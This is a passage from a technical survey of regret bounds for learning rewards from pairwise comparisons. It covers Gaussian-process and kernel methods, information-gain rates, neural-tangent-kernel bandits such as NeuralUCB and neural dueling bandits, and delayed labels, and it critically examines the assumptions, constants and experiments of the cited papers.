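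Large values of κ also affect the older algorithms' behavior, because these algorithms use κ to set how much uncertainty they add to a score. When this bonus is too large, they keep comparing poor responses long after the labels are sufficient to rule them out. Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested this with 10 features, 30 responses and 2,000 rounds, averaged over 20 trials. Their method, which chooses a pair of responses by adding the two fitted rewards and the uncertainty of the gap between them, had lower regret than the methods of Saha, Bengs and colleagues, and Li and colleagues. The theorem alone cannot explain this result, because with 10 features and 2,000 rounds its second term is κ/2 per round, which is at least 2 since κ is never below 4.

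## Rewards modelled as Gaussian processes

The bounds so far assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. If we don't know the features, we can instead assume that similar responses have similar rewards. A kernel k(u, u′) measures the similarity of two inputs, each a list of q numbers describing a prompt and a response. The linear analysis carries over because every kernel corresponds to a feature map, though often one with infinitely many features. Bounds in terms of d are then infinite, so a quantity called the information gain replaces d.

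### Kernels and the norm bound

Any feature map φ defines a kernel, φ(u)·φ(u′). Conversely, a symmetric function k is the inner product of some feature map if the matrix of its values on any finite set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues. The fitting formulas use only these inner products, so a computer never has to store the features.

The squared exponential and Matérn kernels are both common. The squared exponential kernel is e^(−r²/(2ℓ²)), where r is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length scale. It equals 0.61 at distance ℓ and 0.01 at distance 3ℓ. Matérn kernels also have a parameter ν that sets how smooth the reward is. For ν = 5/2 the kernel is (1 + s + s²/3)e^(−s) with s = √5·r/ℓ, and it equals 0.52 at distance ℓ. As ν grows, the Matérn kernel approaches the squared exponential.

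The reward is still θ·φ(u), and we still assume that θ has length at most B. This length is the norm of the reward function, and the functions with a finite norm form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the rewards of two inputs differ by at most

B·√(k(u, u) + k(u′, u′) − 2k(u, u′)).

With the squared exponential kernel, the rewards of two inputs a tenth of a length scale apart can differ by at most 0.1B. A larger B allows the reward to change faster. Authors usually scale the kernel so that k(u, u) is at most 1, which sets the feature limit L to 1.

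### The same fit as a probability model

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal, with k(u, u′) as the covariance. Suppose the reward is a draw from this distribution and we observe n numerical ratings y with noise variance ρ. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the resulting mean and variance of the reward at u:

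mean = k_uᵀ(G + ρI)⁻¹y, variance = k(u, u) − k_uᵀ(G + ρI)⁻¹k_u.

G is the n × n matrix of similarities between the rated inputs, and k_u lists their similarities to u. The mean equals the least-squares fit with a penalty of ρ on the squared norm. The variance is ρw², where w = ‖φ(u)‖_{V⁻¹} is the uncertainty factor from the linear case.

For example, after one rating of 1 with ρ = 0.25, a Gaussian process with the squared exponential kernel predicts 0.80 at the rated input, with a standard deviation of 0.45. At distance ℓ it predicts 0.49 ± 0.84, and at distance 3ℓ it predicts 0.01 ± 1.00, almost the same as before the rating.

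The two readings share their formulas but make different assumptions about the reward. A draw from the Gaussian process is a sum of infinitely many orthogonal features, each multiplied by an independent normal weight. The squares of these weights add up to infinity, so the draw's norm is infinite and exceeds the bound B. Most regret bounds for comparisons assume a fixed reward with norm at most B and use the Gaussian-process variance only as a measure of uncertainty.

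### Information gain

The information gain of n inputs is log det(I + G/ρ), and Γ is its largest value over all choices of n inputs. Under the Gaussian-process model, the mutual information between the reward and the ratings is half this information gain, and Srinivas and colleagues include the factor of one half in their definition. Because Γ is a maximum, a bound that uses it holds however the learner chooses its inputs.

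The effective dimension at regularisation t is p(t) = tr(G(G + tI)⁻¹). This is the earlier definition with t = nλ, because the nonzero eigenvalues of G are n times those of the covariance matrix of the features. An eigenvalue g contributes g/(g + t) to p(t), and

∫_ρ^∞ g/(g + t) · dt/t = ∫_ρ^∞ (1/t − 1/(g + t)) dt = log(1 + g/ρ).

Adding this up over the eigenvalues gives the identity

log det(I + G/ρ) = ∫_ρ^∞ p(t) dt/t.

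*Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov, 2026) uses this identity to turn bounds on the effective dimension into bounds on Γ. At ρ = 1, a direction with g = 100 adds 0.99 to the effective dimension and 4.6 to the information gain. If k(u, u) is at most 1, the information gain is between p(ρ) and p(ρ)·(1 + log(1 + n/ρ)), so for n = 10,000 and ρ = 1 it is at most 10.2 times p(ρ).

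With only d features, log det(I + G/ρ) equals log(det V_n/det(ρI)), which we already bounded for adaptively chosen comparisons. For features of length at most L, that bound gives

Γ ≤ d·log(1 + nL²/(dρ)).

For 64 features, 10,000 inputs and L = ρ = 1, this is 324, or about 5 per feature. With infinitely many features, Γ can still be finite because most eigenvalues are far below ρ.

### How fast the information gain grows

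Janz and colleagues split the kernel into two parts, k = K_M + R_M. K_M has at most a constant times M^q features, and R_M(u, u) is at most ε_M² at every input. As in the earlier bound for variances that fall as a power of j, each direction that K_M spans counts as at most 1, and the remaining directions add at most their total variance divided by ρ. That total is at most nε_M² for n inputs, so up to a constant

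p(ρ) ≤ M^q + nε_M²/ρ.

For a Matérn kernel, they place a grid with M + 1 points along each side of a q-dimensional unit cube. K_M is the part of the kernel that the values at the grid points determine. R_M(u, u) is the variance left at u after observing a Gaussian process without noise at every grid point. A function of norm 1 that is zero on the grid is at most a constant times M^(−ν) between the grid points, so ε_M² is of order M^(−2ν). The two terms balance at M = (n/ρ)^(1/(2ν + q)), which gives an effective dimension of order (n/ρ)^(q/(2ν + q)). Integrating this power over dt/t changes only the constant, so Γ grows at the same rate.

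The squared exponential kernel is so smooth that a grid would be wasteful. Janz and colleagues approximate it with polynomials instead, and ε_M then falls faster than exponentially in M.

| Reward class | Effective dimension | Information gain Γ |
|---|---|---|
| d features | d | d·log(n/(dρ)) |
| Matérn kernel | (n/ρ)^(q/(2ν + q)) | (n/ρ)^(q/(2ν + q)) |
| Squared exponential kernel | (log(n/ρ))^q / (log log(n/ρ))^q | (log(n/ρ))^(q+1) / (log log(n/ρ))^q |

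The rates for the two kernels cannot be improved beyond constant factors when ρ is between 1 and n. For the Matérn lower bound, Janz and colleagues place the inputs on an evenly spaced lattice, where G has the required number of eigenvalues of order ρ or larger.

The missing constants depend on q and can be important. For n = 10,000 and ρ = 1, the squared exponential formula gives 158 with two input dimensions but 14 million with ten. Γ cannot exceed n·log 2, or about 6,900, so the second value is meaningless. Without its constant, the ten-dimensional formula falls below n only when n exceeds about 10 billion. Logarithmic growth in n therefore does not guarantee a small Γ at realistic sample sizes.

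### Earlier bounds and an unverified assumption

Srinivas and colleagues gave the first regret bounds of this type. For Matérn kernels, they showed that Γ is at most of order n^(q(q+1)/(2ν + q(q+1))), up to logarithmic factors. With ν = 5/2 and q = 2, their bound is n^(6/11), while the sharp rate is n^(2/7). For the squared exponential kernel, their bound on Γ is of order (log n)^(q+1), which is close to the sharp rate.

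Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, lowered the Matérn exponent to q/(2ν + q) and came within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound. They expanded the kernel as Σ_j γ_j ψ_j(u)ψ_j(u′), where each eigenfunction ψ_j has a mean square of 1 over the input space. If the inputs are random, direction j receives an average variance of γ_j. But a learner may choose inputs where ψ_j is unusually large, which raises the information gain. To rule out such large values, they assume that one bound holds for all the eigenfunctions at every input.

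Janz and colleagues know of no proof that this assumption holds for either kernel. The work that Vakili and colleagues cite to support it concerns eigenfunctions of a different operator on a larger domain. Zhou also showed by example in 2002 that the assumption is false for some smooth kernels. Iwazaki avoided it in 2025 and 2026 by transferring the problem to a sphere, which gave the sharp rate for the squared exponential kernel but an extra power of log n for Matérn kernels. The grid argument needs no assumption about eigenfunctions and removes this extra factor, so the rate that many papers had used now has a complete proof.

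### Regret of order Γ√n or √(Γn)

In the linear case, the regret was at most a constant times U, the multiplier in the error bound, times the sum of the uncertainty factors w_t. By the elliptical-potential lemma, that sum is at most √(2Γn) for ρ ≥ 1. If earlier labels influence which inputs come next, the self-normalised bound also makes U grow with Γ:

U = ½√(Γ + 2 log(1/δ)) + √ρ·B.

Multiplying the two gives a regret of order Γ√n, or an average loss of Γ/√n. With d features, this is the d/√n rate from before.

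Srinivas and colleagues proved the smaller √(Γn) guarantee for a reward drawn from the Gaussian process, with finitely many candidates. Their algorithm, GP-UCB, picks the input with the largest sum of the predicted mean and a multiple of the standard deviation. Given the ratings, the reward at each candidate is normally distributed whatever rule the learner used to choose inputs, so the multiple depends on the number of candidates but not on Γ. For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 rounds and 95 percent confidence, it is 7.6 standard deviations for every kernel. For a fixed reward with bounded norm, however, they proved only the Γ√n guarantee for the same algorithm.

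Valko and colleagues removed the additional √Γ for bounded norms in 2013. Their algorithm, SupKernelUCB, divides the observations into batches and keeps the labels in a batch from influencing which inputs belong to it, as the algorithm by Chu and colleagues does for linear rewards. A bound for K candidates then has only a factor of order √log K. Janz and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Lattimore that error bounds for adaptively chosen inputs cannot, in general, avoid the dependence on Γ. A better rate therefore requires a different way of collecting data or an analysis that doesn't use such bounds.

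The simplest label-independent rule always rates the candidate with the largest uncertainty factor w. The variance formula does not contain y, so the learner can compute the whole sequence before seeing any label. Uncertainty never increases as data accumulate, which means that after n ratings every candidate has a w² no larger than the average over the rounds. That average is at most 2Γ/n. With ratings between 0 and 1, the error at every one of K candidates is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

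(√(½ log(2K/δ)) + √ρ·B) · √(2Γ/n).

For 1,000 candidates, 64 features, 10,000 ratings and ρ = B = 1, the first factor is 3.3 at 95 percent confidence, and the bound is 0.84. Replacing that factor with the adaptive multiplier U, which would be 10.1, gives a bound of 2.6. Srinivas and colleagues also note that finding the best set of inputs exactly is computationally intractable, but that this greedy rule achieves at least 63 percent of the maximum information gain.

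The extra √Γ matters much more when Γ grows as a power of n. The next table uses the sharp Matérn rate with ν = 5/2 and fixed ρ.

| Input dimension q | Γ | √(Γ/n) | Data needed to halve it | Γ/√n | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(1/6) | n^(−5/12) | 5.3 times | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 2 | n^(2/7) | n^(−5/14) | 7 times | n^(−3/14) | 25 times |
| 5 | n^(1/2) | n^(−1/4) | 16 times | constant | impossible |
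| 10 | n^(2/3) | n^(−1/6) | 64 times | n^(1/6) | impossible |
| 32 | n^(32/37) | n^(−5/74) | 29,000 times | n^(27/74) | impossible |

With two input dimensions (q = 2), both formulas shrink as n grows. With ten, √(Γ/n) still shrinks slowly, but Γ/√n grows, so it gives no information about the average loss. In general, Γ/√n shrinks only if q is below 2ν. With the weaker bound on Γ by Srinivas and colleagues, Γ/√n would grow as n^(1/22) even for q = 2.

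The older analysis gives a tighter bound if ρ grows with n. Whitehouse, Ramdas and Wu showed in 2023 that GP-UCB's average loss then goes to zero for Matérn kernels. A larger ρ lowers Γ but increases the bias term √ρ·B in U. Setting ρ equal to Γ balances the two parts of U, and the average loss then falls as n^(−ν/(2ν + 2q)). For ν = 5/2 and q = 10 this is n^(−1/10), so halving the loss takes about 1,000 times as much data instead of 64 times.

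Even the better formula is useless for inputs with thousands of coordinates. At q = 4,096, halving √(Γ/n) would take about 2^1640 times as many labels. The rate depends on q because the worst-case inputs fill a q-dimensional cube. If real inputs lie on a smooth surface with m dimensions, the same argument with a grid on that surface should give m in place of q. A kernel can take advantage of such a surface even if it is curved and extends in many linear directions.

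### A kernel for comparisons

A comparison depends on the reward gap h(a, b) = f(a) − f(b), where f is the reward. The natural kernel for it is the inner product of two feature differences. For the pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′), this is

k(a, a′) + k(b, b′) − k(a, b′) − k(b, a′).

*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dueling kernel and credits it to Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024), who also showed that h has the same norm as f. If responses a, b and c are entirely dissimilar, the pairs (a, b) and (a, c) have a correlation of one half under this kernel because they share a. Reversing either pair changes only the sign of the correlation.

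Using comparisons instead of ratings barely changes the growth of Γ. The n comparisons involve 2n responses, and each gap is a difference of two rewards, so the eigenvalues of the dueling matrix are at most twice those of the 2n × 2n similarity matrix of the responses. Γ for n comparisons at noise level ρ is then at most Γ for 2n ratings at ρ/2, which replaces n/ρ with 4n/ρ. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, this multiplies the rate by 1.5 with two input dimensions and by 2.5 with ten. Kayal and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing the eigenvalues of the two kernels, but they rely on the earlier bound by Vakili and colleagues. The argument with the 2n responses also works with the bound by Janz and colleagues, so it doesn't need the unverified assumption.

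With binary labels, the fitted reward no longer has a closed formula. The learner minimises the logistic loss plus a penalty of λ/2 times the squared norm of h. The solution is a weighted sum of n functions, each giving the similarity to one compared pair. The learner therefore has only n weights to find, even if the kernel has infinitely many features, and the problem remains convex. To measure uncertainty, Kayal and colleagues use the Gaussian-process variance with ρ = κλ, because in the worst case a label carries 1/κ times as much information as a rating.

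### Regret bounds for comparisons

Kayal and colleagues compare their result with two others for the same problem. Pásztor and colleagues choose each pair of responses through a two-player game. The first player picks the response with the highest worst-case lower confidence bound against any rival, and the second picks the rival that gives this worst case. Their regret is of order κ²Γ√n. Xu and colleagues (2024) choose each new response optimistically and compare it with the one from the previous round. Their regret bound is of order (Γn)^(3/4), but they don't state how it depends on κ. The next table gives the average loss for ν = 5/2, leaving out logarithms and constants.

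| Work | Total regret | Average loss, q = 2 | Average loss, q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | (Γn)^(3/4) | n^(−1/28) | grows as n^(1/4) |
| Pásztor and colleagues | κ²Γ√n | κ²·n^(−3/14) | grows as κ²·n^(1/6) |
| Kayal and colleagues | √(Γn) | n^(−5/14) | n^(−1/6) |

Kayal and colleagues split the n comparisons into rounds. The first round has √n comparisons, and each later round has √(n × m), where m is the length of the previous round. With n = 10,000, the rounds have 100, 1,000, 3,163 and 5,625 comparisons, and a short fifth round uses the remaining 112. Within a round, the learner repeatedly compares the two remaining candidates whose difference in reward is most uncertain. At the end of the round, it fits the reward using only that round's labels and discards every candidate that is clearly worse than another.

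Within a round, the learner chooses which pairs to compare without using that round's labels. This is meant to remove the additional √Γ, as in the algorithm by Valko and colleagues. Discarding candidates removes κ from the later rounds. If the first round is long enough, each surviving candidate beats any other with probability between 1/4 and 3/4. The slope of the logistic function is then at least 3/16, so 6 can replace κ in every later round.

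The first round, however, must be long enough to discard the poor candidates, even though its labels are still uninformative. The proof requires more than 8κ²Γ comparisons for this, where Γ is here defined with the factor of one half. Since the first round has only √n of the n comparisons, the theorem applies only when n is above 64κ⁴Γ². If rewards lie in [−5, 5], κ is about 22,000, and the required n exceeds 10¹⁹. Although the final rate does not contain κ, the guarantee therefore requires more comparisons than any project could collect.

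The proof also has a gap. To avoid the additional √Γ, Kayal and colleagues write the error at a pair as a weighted sum of the label noise and treat the weights as fixed. For ratings, the weights depend only on which inputs the learner rated. For comparisons, they also depend on the curvature of the logistic loss between the true and the fitted reward, and the fitted reward depends on the labels. The most direct repair bounds the effect of this dependence, but it works only if Γ is small compared with √n. For ν = 5/2, this condition holds in two input dimensions but not in ten. The √(Γn) rate is plausible in higher dimensions too, but the printed proof does not establish it there, and those are the cases where the older Γ/√n formula fails to shrink.

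For a Matérn kernel, solving √(Γ/n) = ε shows that the number of comparisons needed is of order ε^(−(2 + q/ν)). Scarlett and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for ratings in 2017. If that bound also applies to comparisons, they are as good as ratings up to constant and logarithmic factors, apart from the long first round. Kayal and colleagues present this only as an informal argument, because the lower bound is for normally distributed noise and the Bradley-Terry model implies a different distribution. For ν = 5/2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 630 comparisons with two input dimensions and a million with ten.

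### Tests on simulated rewards and restaurant ratings

Kayal and colleagues compared their method with that of Pásztor and colleagues, averaging results over 60 runs. They made the first test functions by assigning random values to ten points between 0 and 1 and fitting a smooth function through them with a squared exponential or Matérn kernel. The learner had 300 comparisons to find the maximum. They also tested the methods on the one-dimensional Ackley function, a standard optimisation test with many local optima, using 2,000 comparisons.

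The third test used 2,563 Yelp reviews of 275 restaurants in Philadelphia, written by 20 users. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model turned each restaurant's reviews into a list of 32 numbers. The users' ratings, rescaled to run from −3 to 3, served as the true rewards. At least half of the 5,500 possible ratings were missing, so the researchers filled them in by collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's ratings from those of other users. In each run, the learner tried to find a random user's favourite restaurant using 2,000 simulated comparisons.

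The method with rounds had lower regret in every test. Its regret stayed roughly constant within each round and dropped when the method discarded candidates. This supports exploring in rounds, but the settings were far from those of the theorem. In the Yelp test, gaps can reach 6, so κ is about 405. With the penalty used there and 95 percent confidence, the theorem requires more than 10¹⁴ comparisons. The researchers also tuned the width of the confidence intervals for each method, choosing a multiplier of 0.1 for their own. Under the theorem, that multiplier would be at least 74 in the first round and at least 9 in later ones.

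The experiments also don't test the growth rates of Γ. In one dimension, all the kernels give a small Γ. In the Yelp test q is 32, but 275 restaurants have at most 274 independent reward gaps, which limits Γ regardless of the kernel. All the labels came from the Bradley-Terry model, so the tests provide no evidence about comparisons by real people.

### Query design and decisions with several steps

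Bhatia, Guo and Steinhardt (2023), in *Reward Learning as Doubly Nonparametric Bandits*, study which queries a learner should make when it only needs a good policy at the end. They model both rewards and policies with kernels. The learner selects policies to query, receives noisy values of their true reward, fits a reward by penalised least squares and outputs a policy that is good under the fit. Bhatia and colleagues bound the reward that this policy loses and choose the queries that minimise the bound. The resulting rate depends mainly on how quickly the eigenvalues of an operator on the two function spaces fall.

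This work extends the optimal designs for linear rewards, whose guarantee contains √d and is therefore infinite for a kernel with infinitely many features. In the special case of optimising a function with a Gaussian process, its bounds match or improve on known guarantees for the Matérn kernel. But it does not deal with κ, because the learner observes noisy rewards instead of choices between two options.

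*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) extends the theory of comparisons to decisions with H steps. In each episode, the learner runs two policies from the same starting state, and an annotator gives one label comparing the two complete sequences. The learner must work out which steps produced the reward and how actions change the state. Both the rewards and the transitions have bounded norms under a known kernel.

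The learner cannot use the uncertainty bonus from the one-step problem here, because the transitions are random and it cannot know how uncertain a sequence is before running it. Pavlovic and colleagues instead add a random function to the fitted reward, drawn from a Gaussian process that varies most where the data are sparse. Such a draw has an infinite norm, so the usual proof does not apply. They show that with high probability the draw is close to a function with a moderate norm, and they choose the penalties to limit that norm.

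With β = 1 + 2ν/q, their average loss over n episodes is of order

κ · max(H^2.5·n^(−(β−1)²/(2β(β+1))), H³·n^(−(β−1)/(2(β+1)))),

up to logarithms, where q now counts the coordinates of the state and action together. Pavlovic and colleagues present this as the first algorithm for comparisons in this setting whose average loss goes to zero for every Matérn kernel, and it runs in polynomial time. For ν = 5/2, the loss eventually falls as n^(−0.20) with q = 2 and as n^(−1/30) with q = 10. Halving it then takes about 33 times as many episodes in the first case and a billion times as many in the second.

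The bound still contains the factor κ, which is about 22,000 for ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. The theorem also assumes bounded eigenfunctions, which Janz and colleagues describe as unverified for Matérn kernels. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better rate is possible. The known method for achieving optimal rates divides the input space into regions and learns about each one separately, but a single label for a whole sequence can depend on many regions.

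## Very wide neural networks

A kernel removes the need for a finite list of features, but someone still has to choose the kernel, whereas a very wide neural network determines its own. If training barely moves the network's weights from their random starting values, the network behaves like a linear model, and the bounds for linear rewards and Gaussian processes also apply to it. The bounds then require the network to be sufficiently wide and include a term that measures how well its kernel suits the true reward.

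### How a wide network becomes linear

Let f(u; W) be the output of a network with p weights W on input u. Near the starting weights W₀,

f(u; W) ≈ f(u; W₀) + g(u)·(W − W₀),

where the gradient g(u) lists how fast the output changes with each weight at W₀. The right side is linear in the unknown W − W₀, and its p features g(u) stay fixed during training.

Width makes this approximation accurate because small changes to many units add up. Suppose a network has one layer of m units, where unit j computes max(0, w_j·u) (a ReLU), and the network adds these values with random signs and divides by √m. Suppose also that the entries of each w_j start as standard normal numbers and u has length 1. The smallest change that raises the output by 1 moves the weights of each active unit, meaning one with w_j·u > 0, by only 2/√m. With 10,000 units that is 0.02, and about 0.4 percent of the units switch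 off. The gradient depends on which units are active, so it hardly changes. With 20 units, the weights of each active unit move by 0.45 and about 9 percent of the units switch off.

As m grows, the inner product g(u)·g(u′) approaches a fixed function, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel. Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, give its formula for a two-layer ReLU network. For inputs of length 1 at an angle α, with c = cos α, it is

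k(u, u′) = (2c(π − α) + √(1 − c²))/π.

The kernel equals 2 for identical inputs, 0.94 for inputs 60 degrees apart, 0.32 for inputs at a right angle and 0 for opposite inputs. Salgia and colleagues also prove that a wide enough trained network predicts almost the same values as penalised least squares with this kernel.

### NeuralUCB

Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, turned this approximation into a bandit algorithm called NeuralUCB. In each of n rounds, the learner sees K candidates, picks one and receives a noisy rating whose mean lies between 0 and 1. It trains the network by least squares, with a penalty on the distance from W₀, and picks the candidate with the largest value of

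f(u; W) + γ·√(g(u)ᵀZ⁻¹g(u)/m).

Here γ sets the amount of exploration, and Z is λI plus the sum of ggᵀ/m over the inputs picked so far. This is the optimistic rule for linear rewards with the gradient as the feature vector.

Applying the linear bound directly to a network with p weights would give a regret of order p√n over n rounds, or p/√n per round. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Zhou and colleagues used a network with 784,100 weights for 15,000 rounds. For these values p/√n is 6,400, and even the smaller rate √(p/n) is 7.2, although no round can lose more than 1. Both formulas exceed 1 whenever p exceeds n, so they are useless for networks this large.

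Zhou and colleagues therefore use the kernel matrix H of all nK candidates, including those that the learner did not pick. With D = log det(I + H/λ), they define the effective dimension as

D/log(1 + nK/λ).

Dividing by the logarithm puts the result on the scale of a number of features. For a kernel with d features of length at most 1, it never exceeds d. If training runs long enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

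regret ≤ 3√n · √(D + 2) · (ν√(D + 2 + 2 log(1/δ)) + 3√λ·S) + 1,

where ν measures the noise in the ratings. For an effective dimension of 10, four candidates, ν = 1/2 and λ = S = 1, the bound is 2.6 per round after 10,000 rounds at 95 percent confidence. If the effective dimension stays at 10, the bound falls below 1 after about 90,000 rounds.

The norm term S must be at least √(2hᵀH⁻¹h), where h lists the true rewards of all the candidates. The quantity hᵀH⁻¹h is the smallest squared norm of any function in the kernel's space that equals these rewards at the candidates. Zhou and colleagues assume only that the reward is bounded, but their bound is informative only if S stays small. If the reward has norm B in the kernel's space, S = √2·B is large enough for every n. For other rewards S can grow as √n, and the bound then grows at least as fast as n.

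### Required and actual widths

The regret bound does not grow with the width m, but the proof requires a very large m. One lemma requires m to exceed a constant times n⁷L²¹, where n is the number of rounds and L is the number of layers. For 10,000 rounds, two layers and λ = 1, that is about 2 × 10³⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last step of the proof also requires an error term of order n^(8/3)/m^(1/6) to stay below a constant, which raises the required width to order n¹⁶, or about 10⁶⁴ for 10,000 rounds. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their width condition is probably not tight, and they used widths of 20 and 100 in their experiments.

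The simulated problems had four candidates per round, each described by 20 numbers, and nonlinear rewards such as cos(3u·a) for a random vector a. The other tests used four classification datasets, where each class was a candidate and a wrong guess added 1 to the regret. NeuralUCB had much lower regret than methods with linear rewards. It also beat a variant that kept the gradient features fixed at W₀, which is the linear model the theory describes. This suggests that the features improved during training, an effect the bound leaves out. In the simulations, the network also had only 420 weights for 10,000 rounds, so it was outside the regime where p exceeds n.

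### Training on comparisons

*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) replaces ratings with Bradley-Terry comparisons. The learner trains the network with the logistic loss and uses differences of gradients as features. It compares the highest-scoring response with the one that has the largest optimistic advantage over it. The same rule gives a regret of κd√n for linear rewards.

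Their first theorem bounds the error of the reward model itself. With high probability, the predicted gap between any two candidates u and u′ in a round is wrong by at most

U·w(u, u′) + 2ε, with U = κ√(D′ + 2 log(1/δ)) + B√(κλ) + 1.

As before, w is the pair's uncertainty factor, now computed from gradient differences divided by √m. B bounds the norm term, and D′ plays the role of D. The error ε comes from treating the network as linear and is of order n^(4/3)/m^(1/6). If we ignore constants and logarithms, reducing ε to 0.01 at n = 10,000 requires a width m of 10⁴⁴. At width 50, which Verma and colleagues used in their experiments, ε is more than 100,000.

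The regret is of order κD′√n, where

D′ = log det(I + H′/(κλ)).

In every round, H′ sums zzᵀ over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs of candidates, where z is now the pair's scaled gradient difference, although an annotator labels only one of these pairs. This sum equals K times the spread of the K candidates around their mean, so the pairs count for no more than K copies of each candidate. Dividing by κ, which is 9.5 when rewards lie between −1 and 1 as the theorem assumes, reduces D′. With five candidates, D′ is therefore no larger than D, the corresponding quantity for NeuralUCB, at the same λ. Verma and colleagues expect D′ to be larger because it covers so many more vectors. The smaller bound on D′ does not make comparisons easier than ratings, because κ also multiplies the regret.

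In simulations with five candidates, each described by five numbers, both of their algorithms had lower regret than three methods with linear rewards. Regret rose as they increased the number of candidates, or the number of values describing each one, to 25. One of the simulated rewards was 10(u·θ)², which averages about 5.6 for their random inputs and can approach 250, so it violates the theorem's limit. The tests show that fitting a linear model to a nonlinear reward increases regret, but they don't isolate what the network adds because the baselines don't include a kernel method.

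### Reducing the dependence on κ

For linear rewards, Faury and colleagues reduced κ to √κ by weighting each label by its variance. Their noise bound depends explicitly on the number of features, which is p for a network. Bae and Lee prove a new inequality without that term by tracking the squared length of the accumulated noise rather than controlling the noise in all p coordinates.

Each round adds two terms to this squared length. One is the new label's noise times a quantity that depends only on the new input and the earlier rounds, so it averages zero. The other is the squared noise times the current uncertainty. Freedman's inequality, a classical tail bound that uses the variance, controls the sum of the zero-mean terms. The elliptical-potential lemma controls the rest. For labels of 0 or 1 and features of length at most 1, the accumulated noise after n rounds is then at most

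8√(D·log(4n²/δ)) + (4/√λ)·log(4n²/δ),

where D is now the log-determinant with each label weighted by its variance. Neither κ nor p appears, but the constants are large. For D = 100, n = 10,000 and λ = 1, the bound is 473 at 95 percent confidence. The inequality that Verma and colleagues use gives 10.3√κ for the same log-determinant, which is smaller unless κ exceeds about 2,100, or a reward gap of 7.7.

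With the new inequality, the regret of Bae and Lee's first algorithm is of order D√(κn) instead of κD√n. They state that this improvement extends to comparisons. Their second algorithm weights labels by the variance that the network predicts. The leading term of its regret bound is of order D√(n/κ*), where a large κ* means that the best options nearly always succeed. But the bound also has a term of order S⁴κD², which is 1.5 million when S = 1, D = 100 and κ = 150, so the bound is uninformative before round 1.5 million.

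Bae and Lee's experiments covered three simulated rewards and three classification datasets. The second algorithm had the lowest regret, and the methods with linear rewards had the highest. The simulations ran for 2,000 rounds with networks of width 20. Bae and Lee fixed κ at 10 and S at 1 in the exploration bonus, and tuned only λ and a multiplier for the amount of exploration. One simulated reward was 20·cos(u·θ), which can reach 20 and makes the true κ about 485 million. The experiments therefore support using variance weighting in practice, but with constants far from those in the theorem.

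### Labels that arrive late

*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies annotators who answer late or not at all. Each label arrives within M rounds with a known probability a, and the learner discards any that arrive later. The loss counts a missing label as 0, the same value as a preference for the other response, and divides each label that arrived by a. This division makes the labels correct on average once the waiting period has passed. At most M recent labels are still pending at any time, and these distort the fit.

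For linear rewards, they bound the regret by

κ · (√d + M) · d√n/a,

up to logarithms, and simplify this to Mκd√n/a. If 80 percent of the labels arrive within 100 rounds, M/a multiplies the usual rate by 125. The simplification requires M to be at least about √d. With immediate labels, the unsimplified bound is larger than the usual κd√n by a factor of about √d, even though Wang and colleagues state that the two agree. They also extend the method to wide networks, with a regret that grows more slowly than n.

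Much of this penalty may come from the estimator. If the delay does not depend on the answer, a team can leave unanswered comparisons out of the fit, and the remaining labels are unbiased. Apart from the last M rounds, the lost data raises the error by a factor of only about 1/√a, or 1.12 in the example.

### Effective dimensions that cannot be compared

The definitions above give different values for the same data. Suppose a learner sees five candidates in each of 10,000 rounds. Their feature vectors have length 1 and are spread evenly over 64 directions, with λ = 1 and κ = 9.5. In the table, H₁ is the kernel matrix for one input per round, and H is the kernel matrix for all the candidates.

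| Source | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Salgia and colleagues, effective dimension | tr(H₁(H₁ + λI)⁻¹) | 64 |
| Salgia and colleagues, information gain | log det(I + H₁/λ), largest over possible inputs | 324 |
| Zhou and colleagues | log det(I + H/λ)/log(1 + nK/λ) | 39 |
| Verma and colleagues | log det(I + H′/(κλ)) | 371 |
| Bae and Lee | log det(I + H/(4λ)) | 338 |

An effective dimension of 39 in one paper can therefore describe the same data as 371 in another. Bae and Lee note that their definition agrees with those of Zhou et al. and Verma et al. up to logarithmic factors. That is true for fixed K and κ, but the difference can be larger if many eigenvalues are small. For example, if the log-determinant grows as n^0.9, multiplying the amount of data by K multiplies the log-determinant by K^0.9.

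### The worst case

The main objection to these bounds is that they can grow as fast as n or faster. Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, show this for NeuralUCB and for Neural Thompson Sampling, a related algorithm that explores by drawing random rewards around the network's predictions. Without constants, the NeuralUCB bound is

√n · (D + S√(λD)).

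H has nK eigenvalues. A large eigenvalue adds to D, and a small one adds to S² if the reward vector h has a component along its eigenvector. So if h has at least a constant component along every eigenvector, each of the nK eigenvectors raises D or S, and the bound is at least of order n.

The example that Deb and colleagues give for such an h is impossible. They place h at 45 degrees to every eigenvector, but the squared cosines must add up to 1, so this works for at most two eigenvectors. The argument works if each candidate's true reward is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The squared component of h along every eigenvector then averages at least 1/4, so some choice of these rewards makes S² at least tr(H⁻¹)/4. By Cauchy–Schwarz, each direction adds at least 1/2 to D + S√(λD), and the bound is at least Kn^(3/2)/2. For four candidates and 10,000 rounds,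 that is 2 million, while the regret cannot exceed 10,000.

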